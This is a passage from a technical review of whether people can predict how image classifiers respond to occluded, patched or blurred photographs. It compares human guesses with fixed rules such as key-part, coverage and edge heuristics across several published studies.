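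Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other twenty, when guessing would give 50%. Even for the hardest of the five, they were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the twenty. They did well with one of the five that used a large language model to rate how factual a post sounded, but badly with a simple algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, because few people thought of commas.

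The result for alignment is less surprising than it looks because the researchers produced some of the misaligned algorithms by adding random noise to the rankings, which nobody could have predicted. The comma rule is more informative, since anyone who had thought of it could have applied it easily. In the groups with a predictable algorithm, 61% of participants described its rule closely or exactly. Fewer than 1% did in the other groups, despite the examples and feedback.

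None of the 25 algorithms classified images, but the three conditions help explain the results for saliency maps. Popowski and colleagues suggest that explanations of which features matter work by making ideas available. Maps did this in the cat-and-horse study, where people began to name legs and tails. But a map cannot align the network's judgments with the person's. Someone may correctly conclude that a network relies on the front of a train and still be wrong about whether a half-covered front is enough for the network. Examples of the network's outputs could correct this only if they included fronts covered to different degrees.

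Popowski and colleagues use a classifier of cats and dogs as an example. If it is accurate, people can predict its outputs because they know what cats and dogs look like. If it often makes mistakes, it doesn't meet the third condition, even though the idea behind it is just as simple. A classifier that is accurate on clear pictures may therefore stop being predictable when blur makes it unreliable.

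### Models that forecast their own losses

An alternative to showing people the model's behaviour is to ask the model how it will behave. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested this on 27 open vision-language models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in text.

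For each kind of damage to the picture, such as blur or occlusion, a model received three example questions at one level of severity and estimated how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. The researchers then measured its accuracy on such questions and compared the drop in accuracy it had forecast with the actual drop. They also used the average drop of the other open models as an alternative forecast.

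Of the 25 open models in the analysis of blur and occlusion, 24 forecast a loss of accuracy under blur and 23 under occlusion. But 23 of them overestimated the loss under blur, and 18 under occlusion. Many forecast that their accuracy would fall to zero, when on multiple-choice questions it fell only to the level of guessing. For nearly every model and every kind of damage, the other models' average was a better guide to the loss than the model's own forecast.

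Across blur, occlusion, noise and image compression, forecasts by the proprietary models GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only two and three percentage points further from the true drops than the other models' average was, compared with 15 points for the open models. These results still don't favour asking a model over looking up how other models did on similarly damaged pictures.

Kim and Moon also tested whether models could learn from their own results. When a model received a record of 15 past answers on one kind of visual task, marked right or wrong, the average error of its forecasts for such tasks fell from 22 percentage points to 12. The same answers without the marks reduced the error only to 19 points. The models mainly learned from the marked record how often they were right. Kim and Moon then trained three models on their own past accuracy on different kinds of task and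 on damaged pictures. Their forecasts came closer to their overall accuracy, but the models still could not reliably tell which of two unfamiliar kinds of task would be harder for them. With damaged pictures, they picked the harder of two conditions 66 to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for predictions based on the other models' average.

People may have a similar difficulty, since many of Glasgow's participants seemed to learn that the classifier made mistakes without learning where. The other models' average has the same limitation for somebody predicting an image classifier. They can use it to estimate how much a certain amount of blur usually lowers accuracy, but not to tell whether the classifier will fail to recognize the train in a particular image.

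### When showing was not enough

The blurring task produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with this view. Participants had already seen 32 solved pairs showing exactly the behavior they had to predict, but they were still right only about 61% of the time, and even the oracle map did not reliably help.

The groups were small, and people may have had trouble reading the oracle map, as they did with the first version of the structured attention graph. But people learned little from the pairs themselves, and neither explanation removes that difficulty. Each pair showed one photograph with one blur, and the next question showed another photograph with the blur somewhere else. Students with the graph had a much easier task because they could compare several coverings of the photograph they were judging. Shitole and colleagues did not test whether those students could then predict the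 network's response to a new photograph without its graph.

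## People compared with fixed rules on occluded images

The three views imply different results when people are compared with a fixed rule. If people can anticipate a network's output from the picture alone, they should beat a rule such as "pick the copy whose centre is uncovered" even without examples. If they first need to see how the network behaves, they should beat the rule only when they have examples. If they assume that the network recognises images as they do, they should score about as well as a rule that picks whichever copy a person would find easier to recognise. The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues appears to be the only one that has scored people and such rules on the same covered photographs.

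### Two patches on one photograph

The questions in the study were about units in an InceptionV1 network. Each layer has many channels, and each channel produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position in the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues called a channel a "unit" and averaged its grid to get one number, the unit's activation. They drew 18 units at random, one from each of two branches in nine layers. From about 600,000 photographs, they used ten of those that activated each unit most strongly, which gave 180 different questions.

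The square patch was 40% as wide as the picture, so it covered 16% of the area. Each pair consisted of the copies with the highest and lowest activation. For example, if a unit responds to wheels, the low-activation copy of a train photograph would have the patch over the wheels, while the high-activation copy might have it over the sky. The two patch positions could overlap, which made some pairs look much alike.

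Participants also saw the uncovered photograph and had to pick the high copy. Each of the five groups of fifty people had different reference images to show what the unit responded to.

| Reference images | What participants saw beside the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 60% |
| Synthetic | Nine images that an algorithm had built to activate the unit as strongly as possible | 67% |
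| Natural | Nine photographs that strongly activated the unit | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five such photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Nine such photographs, blurred except for the square that mattered most to the unit | 66–67% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but its results section and the table give 67%. The margins of error (two standard errors) were between three and five points. The group without references scored significantly lower than each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

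Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Participants with references had to answer all four questions in a practice block correctly before they could start, and everyone then answered 18 main questions without feedback, mixed with three obvious ones. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who needed more than five practice blocks, missed more than one obvious question, always chose the same side, rushed the instructions, or took too little or too much time overall. Zimmermann and Borowski also answered all 180 questions under each of the five conditions. They scored only one to six points higher than the participants, even though they had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly.

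The blurred references came closest to showing people which part of the image mattered, but they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Even after seeing the important region marked by a sharp square in nine examples, people could not reliably predict its effect in a tenth. They may have had trouble working out what the sharp squares had in common, or finding the same thing in a new photograph.

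### Four fixed rules

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored four strategies that ignore the reference images. The last column of the table lists the closest idea from the blurring task for each strategy, though none matches exactly.

| Fixed rule | Picks the copy whose patch | Accuracy | Nearest idea in the blurring task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | lies farther from the centre | Below 63% | Remarks about "the middle" |
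| Main object | hides less of the most prominent object | 63% | Coverage rule |
| Variance | covers the less varied region | 63% | Edge rule |
| Saliency | covers the less eye-catching region | Below 63% | Key-part rule |

The object rule is the fairest match because it compares how much of the object each patch hides. But it only ranks the two copies, whereas the coverage rule sets a limit beyond which it predicts the model will miss the object. A patch covering 16% of a picture could not hide most of a large object.

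The variance rule uses the standard deviation of the pixels under the patch, which is low for plain sky and high for a patterned coat. Edges raise the standard deviation, but it measures contrast more than edges because it does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. For example, a row of four hidden pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 contains one edge and a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 contains three, but both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

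The saliency rule used DeepGaze IIE, which predicts where people will look in a photograph. People may look at the front of a train because it helps identify the train, or at a passenger in a red coat who has nothing to do with the label. A true key-part rule would need information about what the unit responds to, which none of the four rules had.

People without references scored three points below the two best rules, so on these photographs their judgement was no improvement on the rules. People with references scored three or four points above the two rules, which is about the margin of error. The rules' scores are uncertain too, because they come from only 180 questions. With a different set of photographs, a rule that scored 63% here could easily score anywhere from 56% to 70%. The comparison also slightly favours the rules, because the best two of the four were chosen after the results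 were known.

The object rule is less mechanical than the others, because somebody has to decide what the main object is. Three of the researchers applied it by hand, and their average score was 63%. They could not reach a clear answer on 58 of the 180 questions, often because the photograph had no single main object, and the analysis replaced uncertain answers with coin tosses. Taking the majority vote of the three raises the rule's score to 70%. This is higher than any group of participants scored, but the comparison is unfair because pooling three opinions removes some individual mistakes, and nobody pooled the participants' answers. The result still suggests that the rule works well when it gives a clear answer. If the majority vote was right on about half of the 58 unclear questions, as expected from coin tosses, it was right on about 80% of the other 122.

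### Whether people were following a rule

Two strategies can have the same accuracy and still choose differently on most of the difficult questions. To compare the choices themselves, Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Suppose that two people answer 20 questions and agree on 14, or 70%. If each chose the left copy ten times, they would be expected to agree on half the questions by chance, so κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If each chose the left copy 16 times, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ is only 0.06.

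Average agreement between pairs of participants, and between participants and rules, was at most 0.40. If people chose left and right equally often, this means they gave the same answer on at most about 70% of the questions. Participants' answers therefore overlapped somewhat, but no single rule accounts for them. Participants who saw natural photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images, agreed with each other more than those who saw only synthetic images, perhaps because photographs are more familiar.

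Measured by κ, the saliency rule agreed with participants most, followed by the variance rule and then the centre rule. The researchers did not calculate κ for the object rule because so many questions had no clear answer. Participants seem to have leaned towards the copy that left the most eye-catching region visible, although the variance rule was right more often. This fits belief projection, since a person who wants to recognise a picture would also prefer to keep that region visible. A κ value for the object rule would make the evidence stronger, because that rule might have matched people's choices even better.

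### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The two copies sometimes differed greatly in activation and sometimes hardly at all. The researchers measured the gap relative to the uncovered photograph:

relative difference = (higher activation − lower activation) / activation of the uncovered photograph

If a photograph has an activation of 10 and its copies have 9 and 4, the relative difference is 0.5. If the copies have 9 and 8.5, it is 0.05. People tended to be right more often when the difference was larger, and this trend was stronger in one of the two branches. So people did notice some of what affected the units, mainly when covering it had a large effect.

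Accuracy also varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. It was near or just above chance for most units and high for a few. One of those few, in a late layer, seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a combination easy to spot in both the references and the photographs. For one unit in an early layer, people scored clearly below chance, so something in those pictures must have led them to choose the wrong copy. The results for individual photographs are less reliable because only five people in each group answered each question.

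These pairs were probably easier than most that a user would meet. The researchers chose the photographs that activated each unit most, and the best and worst places for the patch. In everyday images, a lamp post or a smear on the lens can be anywhere, and two random positions would usually differ less than the two extremes.

The study also measured units rather than labels, and the network may still output "train" even if covering the wheels stops a unit from responding to them. For the covered photographs, the network's five highest-scoring labels overlapped with those for the uncovered photograph in 97.8% of cases. This is a loose test, because the top label could have changed while another of the five remained, but it gives no sign that the patches badly disrupted the network's output. The engineering students in Shitole's study did choose between covered copies based on the final label,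 and their accuracy without an aid was close to chance.

### A fixed rule for whole photographs

The patch experiment developed from an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two different, uncovered photographs activated a unit more strongly. In a laboratory experiment with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with natural reference images, 82% with synthetic ones and close to chance with none. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task online with 260 people, accuracy fell to 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones.

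Natural references helped people far more with whole photographs than with covered copies, where they raised accuracy only from 60% to about 67%. If the references all show dogs and only one of the two photographs has a dog, a person can match the subject without knowing which part of a dog matters. This shortcut doesn't work with two covered copies of one photograph, because both have the same subject.

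A later study turned the matching into a fixed rule. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a model trained to imitate human judgements of how similar two images are. For each of the two photographs, the rule calculates

score = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating references

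and favours the photograph with the higher score. One with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 would score 0.3 and beat one with 0.4 and 0.35, which scores only 0.05. The rule converts the gap between the scores into a probability of answering correctly, and averages this over 20 pairs for each unit.

These averages had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated given the noise in the human data. They then used the rule to select units that should be very easy or very hard, and 236 new participants scored close to the predictions. The similar-example rule therefore seems to explain a good deal of how well people do with whole photographs. However, the correlation shows only that the same units are hard for people and for the rule, not that people's choices match the rule's. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) also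 takes a similar approach, replacing human participants with similarity models in an odd-one-out test.

### Newer networks

InceptionV1 was seven years old when people judged its patches. Newer networks make fewer mistakes, but people were no better at predicting them in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested nine networks with whole photographs and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With natural references, people scored about 80% on all of them, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1.

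Even that 80% accuracy depended on extreme examples. The researchers repeated the task on two networks using less extreme photographs, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. If the same is true of covered copies, the 60% to 67% in the patch experiment overstates how well people would do with more ordinary photographs.

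A unit can also be hard to predict because it responds to several unrelated things. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single units with combinations of units that an algorithm had selected to isolate one visual pattern. For a ResNet50 network, people scored 85.1% on the combinations and 76.2% on the single units, in a task designed to make it harder to succeed by matching what the images showed. Some errors in the patch experiment may therefore reflect the choice of single units. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that accuracy in a similar patch task with 174 participants also depended on which network people were judging.

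The most recent comparison is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). It first checked the whole-photograph task by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. They could apparently rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references. The baseline for an 80% score on this task is therefore somewhat above 50% and differs between networks. The patch experiment avoids this problem because it had no weakly activating references and directly measured a group that saw no references at all.

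For their main experiments, the researchers extracted visual patterns, or features, from the last layers of six vision transformers. In one experiment, participants studied a feature's synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The researchers scored each click against a heat map from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the feature's response changes. Clicking was therefore close to predicting which region would change the response most if covered.

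To make the networks comparable, the score is 50 for a click on a region of average importance and 100 for the most important point. If *p* is the share of the picture that is less important than the clicked point, and *m* is the share that is less important than the average, a click above the average scores

100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*))

With *m* at 0.70 and *p* at 0.91, for example, the score is 85.

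| Network | Training | Median click score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the conventional network of the same size. The scores are well above 50, so people can often locate what matters to a newer network when they have this much help. These scores cannot be compared with the 67% from the patch experiment, because clicking on a region and choosing between two copies are different measures. The exact scores also depend on the method used to make the heat map. With a second method, the same clicks scored 6 to 14 points lower, although the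 order of the networks stayed broadly the same.

Colin and colleagues conclude that how well a network performs is unrelated to how well people understand its features. Their evidence is weak because it comes from only six networks. The correlation between click scores and classification accuracy was −0.48, but with six networks, only a correlation stronger than about −0.8 would be statistically significant. The similarity rule, applied to 835 networks in the 2024 study, gave a correlation of −0.54, so more accurate classifiers probably have units that are somewhat harder to understand.

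The compactness of a network's features predicted its click score better. Networks whose features responded to small, concentrated regions had higher scores (a correlation of 0.91), probably because a compact region gives people something definite to look for. People's confidence was a poor predictor. In a separate experiment, participants described features in words and rated how sure they were, and they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score.

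## Whether hiding the key part changes the output

The key-part, coverage and no-new-detections rules are claims about classifiers, so researchers can test them without asking people for predictions. They hide parts of a photograph and run the classifier on it. In most of these tests they examine the final label, rather than the response of a single unit as in the patch experiment.

### How little of a photograph is enough

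The sufficient regions that Shitole and colleagues used in their structured attention graphs show how little of a photograph a network needs to keep its label. Formally, a set *N* of the photograph's 49 patches is a sufficient region for the label *c* if

*f*(*c*, *N*) ≥ 0.9 × *f*(*c*, whole photograph)

and no smaller set inside it passes the same test. Here *f* is the network's confidence, measured with everything outside *N* blacked out. If the whole photograph scores 0.80, a sufficient region must score at least 0.72.

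Testing every combination of 49 patches would take more than 500 trillion runs of the network for each photograph. The researchers used a beam search, which follows a limited number of candidates at once:

1. Rank the patches with a saliency map and start one candidate from each of the top patches.
2. Extend each candidate in up to 15 ways, adding one highly ranked patch each time.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the best, up to 15 in the widest search.
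4. Repeat until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

The search used a VGG network and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the picture. The rest needed 11 to 49 patches.

A network can give the same label when most of the picture is hidden, but only if the right fifth remains. The search chose that fifth from a vast number of possibilities, and a random covering would rarely leave it visible. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites an earlier experiment that removed half of each picture at random. A ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a transformer, still reached 70%.

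The number of sufficient regions matters more than their size for the key-part rule. A patch is needed to keep 90% of the confidence only if every sufficient region contains it. If a photograph has two sufficient regions that share no patch, covering any single patch leaves at least one of them whole.

Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per photograph, but in their breakdown by photograph, 79% had only one, 15% had two, 2% had three and 1% had four. These photographs contribute only about 1.2 to the average, so the remaining 3% would have to average more than 20 regions, and the reported spread is far too small for that. Either the two figures are counts of different things or one of them is wrong.

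Even in the breakdown, which is the more cautious estimate, 18% of photographs have at least two separate regions. When the researchers let regions share one patch, 31% had between two and five. These are minimum counts, because a search can miss regions, and wider searches found more than narrow ones. Most photographs could therefore have a single key part, but a substantial minority have no single key part.

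### The goldfinch as a logical formula

One of Shitole and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a goldfinch in which three different regions were each enough for a confident label. In a simplified version, suppose that a model answers "goldfinch" if the head is visible, or if the wing and tail are both visible. With A for the head, B for the wing and C for the tail, the formula is

goldfinch = A or (B and C)

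One person might use a key-part rule and expect the classifier to output "goldfinch" only when the head is visible. Another might use a coverage rule and expect that output when at least two of the three parts are visible.

| Head | Wing | Tail | Model's answer | Key-part rule | Coverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | Visible | Goldfinch | Right | Right |
| Visible | Visible | Hidden | Goldfinch | Right | Right |
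| Visible | Hidden | Visible | Goldfinch | Right | Right |
| Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Goldfinch | Right | **Wrong** |
| Hidden | Visible | Visible | Goldfinch | **Wrong** | Right |
| Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Something else | Right | Right |
| Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Something else | Right | Right |
| Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Something else | Right | Right |

Each rule is right in seven of the eight cases, but the cases are not equally common. A small patch that covers only the head always produces the case where the key-part rule fails.

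How often the key-part rule fails depends on how much of the bird is covered. Suppose each part has the same chance *h* of being hidden, independently of the others. When the head is hidden, the rule is wrong if the wing and tail are both visible, which has probability (1 − *h*)². That is 81% if *h* is 0.1, 25% if *h* is 0.5 and 4% if *h* is 0.8. The rule works well on heavily covered birds, as almost any pessimistic rule would, but badly on birds with only the head hidden.

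If the formula were instead A and (B or C), the head would be a key part, and hiding it would always remove the label. A person can't tell from the photograph which formula applies.

### Networks that add up many parts

This kind of formula suits some networks better than others. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search with 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, filling the hidden area with a blurred copy instead of black. They then removed patches from each sufficient region, one at a time, and counted the subsets that kept at least half the original confidence. The table shows six of the networks. Convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet slide small filters across the picture.

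| Network | Type | Sufficient regions | Patches in each | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

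All figures are averages per photograph. There are more regions than in Shitole and colleagues' count because these regions could overlap freely.

In the older convolutional networks, a region that loses a few patches is usually no longer enough to support the prediction, though another region may be. This is close to the goldfinch formula. In Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, confidence tends to fall gradually as patches disappear, as if the network were adding up many small pieces of evidence. Larger regions can't explain the difference, because ConvNeXt-T had smaller regions than VGG19 but 16 times as many of these subsets.

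Jiang and colleagues attributed much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal values, and less of it to whether the network was a transformer. *Distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another, also made DeiT-S behave more like a convolutional network. Networks group similarly when objects are artificially covered. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact*, an undated abstract, reports that transformers were far more robust than ResNet when objects were behind horizontal bars, and that ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers.

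The key-part rule poorly describes a network that adds up evidence from many parts of an image, and the coverage rule describes it better. Knowing a network's age or family isn't enough for a user to choose between the two rules.

### Labels that come from the background

Both rules assume that the evidence for a label lies on the object. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by searching for sets of individual pixels that were enough for a confident classification. An Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and these were often near the picture's borders. For a pizza, they were mainly on the plate's outline and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Someone who covered the pizza and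 expected the network to stop predicting "pizza" could therefore easily be wrong.

The researchers also used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. A ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the full pictures correctly and 94.8% of copies that kept only 5% of the pixels, about 50 in each picture. Four people shown such copies were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A person using belief projection would make the unusual error of expecting the network to miss objects that it labels confidently.

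Knowing which pixels one network needs doesn't help much with another, even one with the same architecture. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting values, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first network's reduced pictures.

Keeping only scattered pixels does not resemble the way real objects are hidden, and a search over single pixels can exploit quirks that a search over large patches would miss. Carter and colleagues argue that the signals are real because new networks trained only on the selected pixels reached 92 to 95% accuracy on new pictures reduced in the same way. However, a trained network had selected the pixels to support its own label, so their arrangement may have revealed that label, which weakens the argument. The border pixels and the bamboo are better evidence that backgrounds matter, because they correspond to things a person can recognise.

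In the Dresden experiments, Müller and colleagues showed a ResNet-152 only the 5% of each picture that people had marked as most relevant. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions, out of 365 categories, for 16 of 20 pictures of lighthouses and windmills, three of 20 pictures of deserts and wheat fields, and none of the pictures of offices and dining rooms. When people had to say whether a marked region matched a given word, they made errors on 4% of the lighthouses and windmills, 10% of the landscapes and 9% of the rooms. Their task was much easier than the network's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the network's results suggest that people can pick out a part of an object that a network can also use to identify it, whereas a room or a landscape may not have such a part.

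The way the region was cut out also mattered for the network. When eye movements determined the visible 5%, people did just as well on the lighthouses and windmills, but the network's successes fell from 16 to 7. The two kinds of region overlapped considerably, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the network did worse because eye movements left scattered round blobs.

### How much has to be hidden

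The coverage rule needs a limit, and participants in the blurring task disagreed widely about where it lay. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of the "more than half" limit in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. Their benchmark, IRUO, consists of objects cut from video frames and partly hidden by real things such as fences, leaves and other animals. They trained networks further on unobstructed objects from 23 categories and compared them with people, after excluding the two worst performers among 20 participants.

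| Who named the object | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B, the best network (2021 design) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2015 design) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 (2014 design) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin-B still named it correctly in 77% of pictures and VGG-16 in 55%, so a person who always predicted a miss would have been wrong more often than right about both models. The researchers left small and blurred pictures out of this comparison. On their full test set, Swin-B named 59.7% of the mostly hidden objects and VGG-16 named 43.0%, so the same person would still usually have been wrong about Swin-B, but right about VGG-16 slightly more often than not.

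A higher limit would probably work better. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a test in which a black rectangle covered a growing share of the box around each object. The model predicted which way the object was facing, so the figures are only a rough guide to how covering an object affects its predicted label.

| Share of the box covered | Accuracy |
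|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

But no single percentage works for every covering, because the pattern also matters. Kassaw and colleagues found that people and Swin-B did almost equally well when a solid box hid most of an object, but people did clearly better than Swin-B when thin lines or a grid hid the same share. Squares four pixels wide or smaller hurt the network more than larger squares did. Lu, in *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions* (2023), varied the pieces from large chunks to fine specks and found that medium-sized pieces were hardest for both models and people. Lu also found that hiding fewer than 10% of the pixels could change a classifier's answer if an algorithm chose the pixels.

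In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested people and networks such as AlexNet and VGG on five kinds of vehicle. People coped with heavy occlusion much better. By 2024, the gap between people and the best network on IRUO was about three points.

Belief projection could mislead people even with such similar averages. On the mostly hidden objects, people and Swin-B would both be right or both be wrong on 97% of the pictures if their errors overlapped as much as possible, but on only 57% if their errors never overlapped.

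### What a patch adds

Shitole and colleagues' logical formulas depend on the assumption that revealing more of the picture never lowers the network's confidence. This isn't always true, because a patch can do more than remove evidence. If the assumption always held, hiding part of the picture could never raise a label's score, and the no-new-detections rule would always hold for any label with its own threshold.

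**Borders.** A network may respond to the edges and corners of the patch itself. Shitole and colleagues rounded their patches slightly for this reason. When they filled the hidden area with a blurred copy of the photograph instead of black, fewer visible patches were enough to keep the network's confidence high. They suggest that black fill lowers the score by creating false boundaries.

The pattern on a patch can matter even more. When Kassaw and colleagues covered more than half of the object with artificial boxes, a DeiT-B network was right 74.8% of the time with black boxes and 35.9% with zebra-print boxes. Swin-B's accuracy hardly changed, at 78.5% and 76.2%. "Zebra" was one of the 23 possible labels, so some of DeiT-B's errors may have come from labeling the image "zebra" because of the print.

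In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the altered images. When half of the squares were blacked out, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid with black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares.

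This happened even when the researchers removed the least eye-catching squares first, which are usually in the background. The key-part rule therefore fails in a second way, because the label can disappear while the key part is still fully visible. Other plain colours had much the same effect as black. Blurring the squares had a weaker effect, although a blurred square also keeps some of the original evidence. A ResNet-50 that had seen blacked-out squares during training changed its answers far less often.

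A vision transformer, ViT-S, mostly kept its original label or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. In the main tests, however, the researchers deleted the hidden squares from the transformer's input, which nobody can do with a real obstruction such as a lamp post. When they blacked out the squares instead, the transformer did worse, but still better than the ResNet. Tousi (2025) found a similar contrast between newer kinds of model. Most vision-only models became much less accurate when something hid part of the object, and their errors favoured particular categories whatever the picture showed. Vision-language models made errors more like people's, with wrong answers related in meaning to the right one.

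The colour of a covering can affect people and networks in opposite ways. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid horizontal bars over 80 objects. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. In the human test, 165 people briefly saw an object behind bars, then a clear picture, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 87.4% of the time with black bars, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours, compared with 93.0% without bars. Among the three kinds of bar, only the difference between black and scene colours was significant. Most transformers followed the human pattern, but the older convolutional networks did worst with black. Someone who judged by their own eyes would wrongly expect these networks to do worse with scene-coloured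 bars than with black ones.

**Distracting objects.** In a network that returns one label, each label's confidence depends on the strength of the others. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a laptop, and the network computes a strength of 3 for "cat", 6 for "laptop" and 1 for everything else combined. Dividing by the total gives "cat" a confidence of 0.30 and "laptop" 0.60, so the answer is "laptop". If a patch over the laptop reduces its strength to 0.5 and leaves the other strengths unchanged, the confidence for "cat" rises to 3 / 4.5, or 0.67, and the answer becomes "cat".

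Hiding part of a picture can raise a classifier's score. In the Dresden study, the ResNet's score for a lighthouse or windmill tended to fall as the researchers revealed more of the picture around it. Jiang and colleagues found small sets of patches that scored higher than the whole photograph. The average confidence of Carter and colleagues' networks was between one and four percentage points higher on 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture than on all of it.

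The no-new-detections rule cannot be right in general for a single-label network, because a label that disappears must be replaced by another. The rule is more likely to hold for a model that compares each label's score with a threshold. Jain and colleagues tested this kind of model on 21,634 photographs of people, blacking out the people and checking the labels for everything else. Those labels changed more in a ResNet-50 than in a transformer. The measure combined lost labels with new ones, so we can't tell from it how often the rule failed.

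The bus and train detector in the blurring task output only "present" or "absent", and a blurred rectangle is more likely to resemble something other than a bus or train. Blur also creates weaker borders than black fill. Participants who noticed that "absent" stayed "absent" may therefore have found a reliable rule for that model, but the rule would be risky to apply to a ResNet that has a thousand labels and is given pictures with a black patch.

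## Whether shape and sharp edges decide the output, and what blur does

The key-part and coverage rules concern which part of an object is hidden and how much of it, while the shape and edge rules concern what kind of detail is still visible. For example, a train in thick fog still looks like a long grey box. Someone using the shape rule expects the classifier to still output "train" because the outline is intact, but someone using the edge rule expects it not to, because the fog has softened every window frame and door.

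Researchers who test such rules distinguish three kinds of visual evidence, or cues:

- **Global shape** is an object's whole outline and the arrangement of its parts.
- **Local shape** is the short contours, corners and curves that make up a part, such as the rim of a wheel.
- **Texture** is a repeating surface pattern, such as fur, brick or the gravel between rails.

The boundaries between them are not exact. One carriage window is a local shape, but a long row of identical windows is close to a texture.

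### A cat with an elephant's skin

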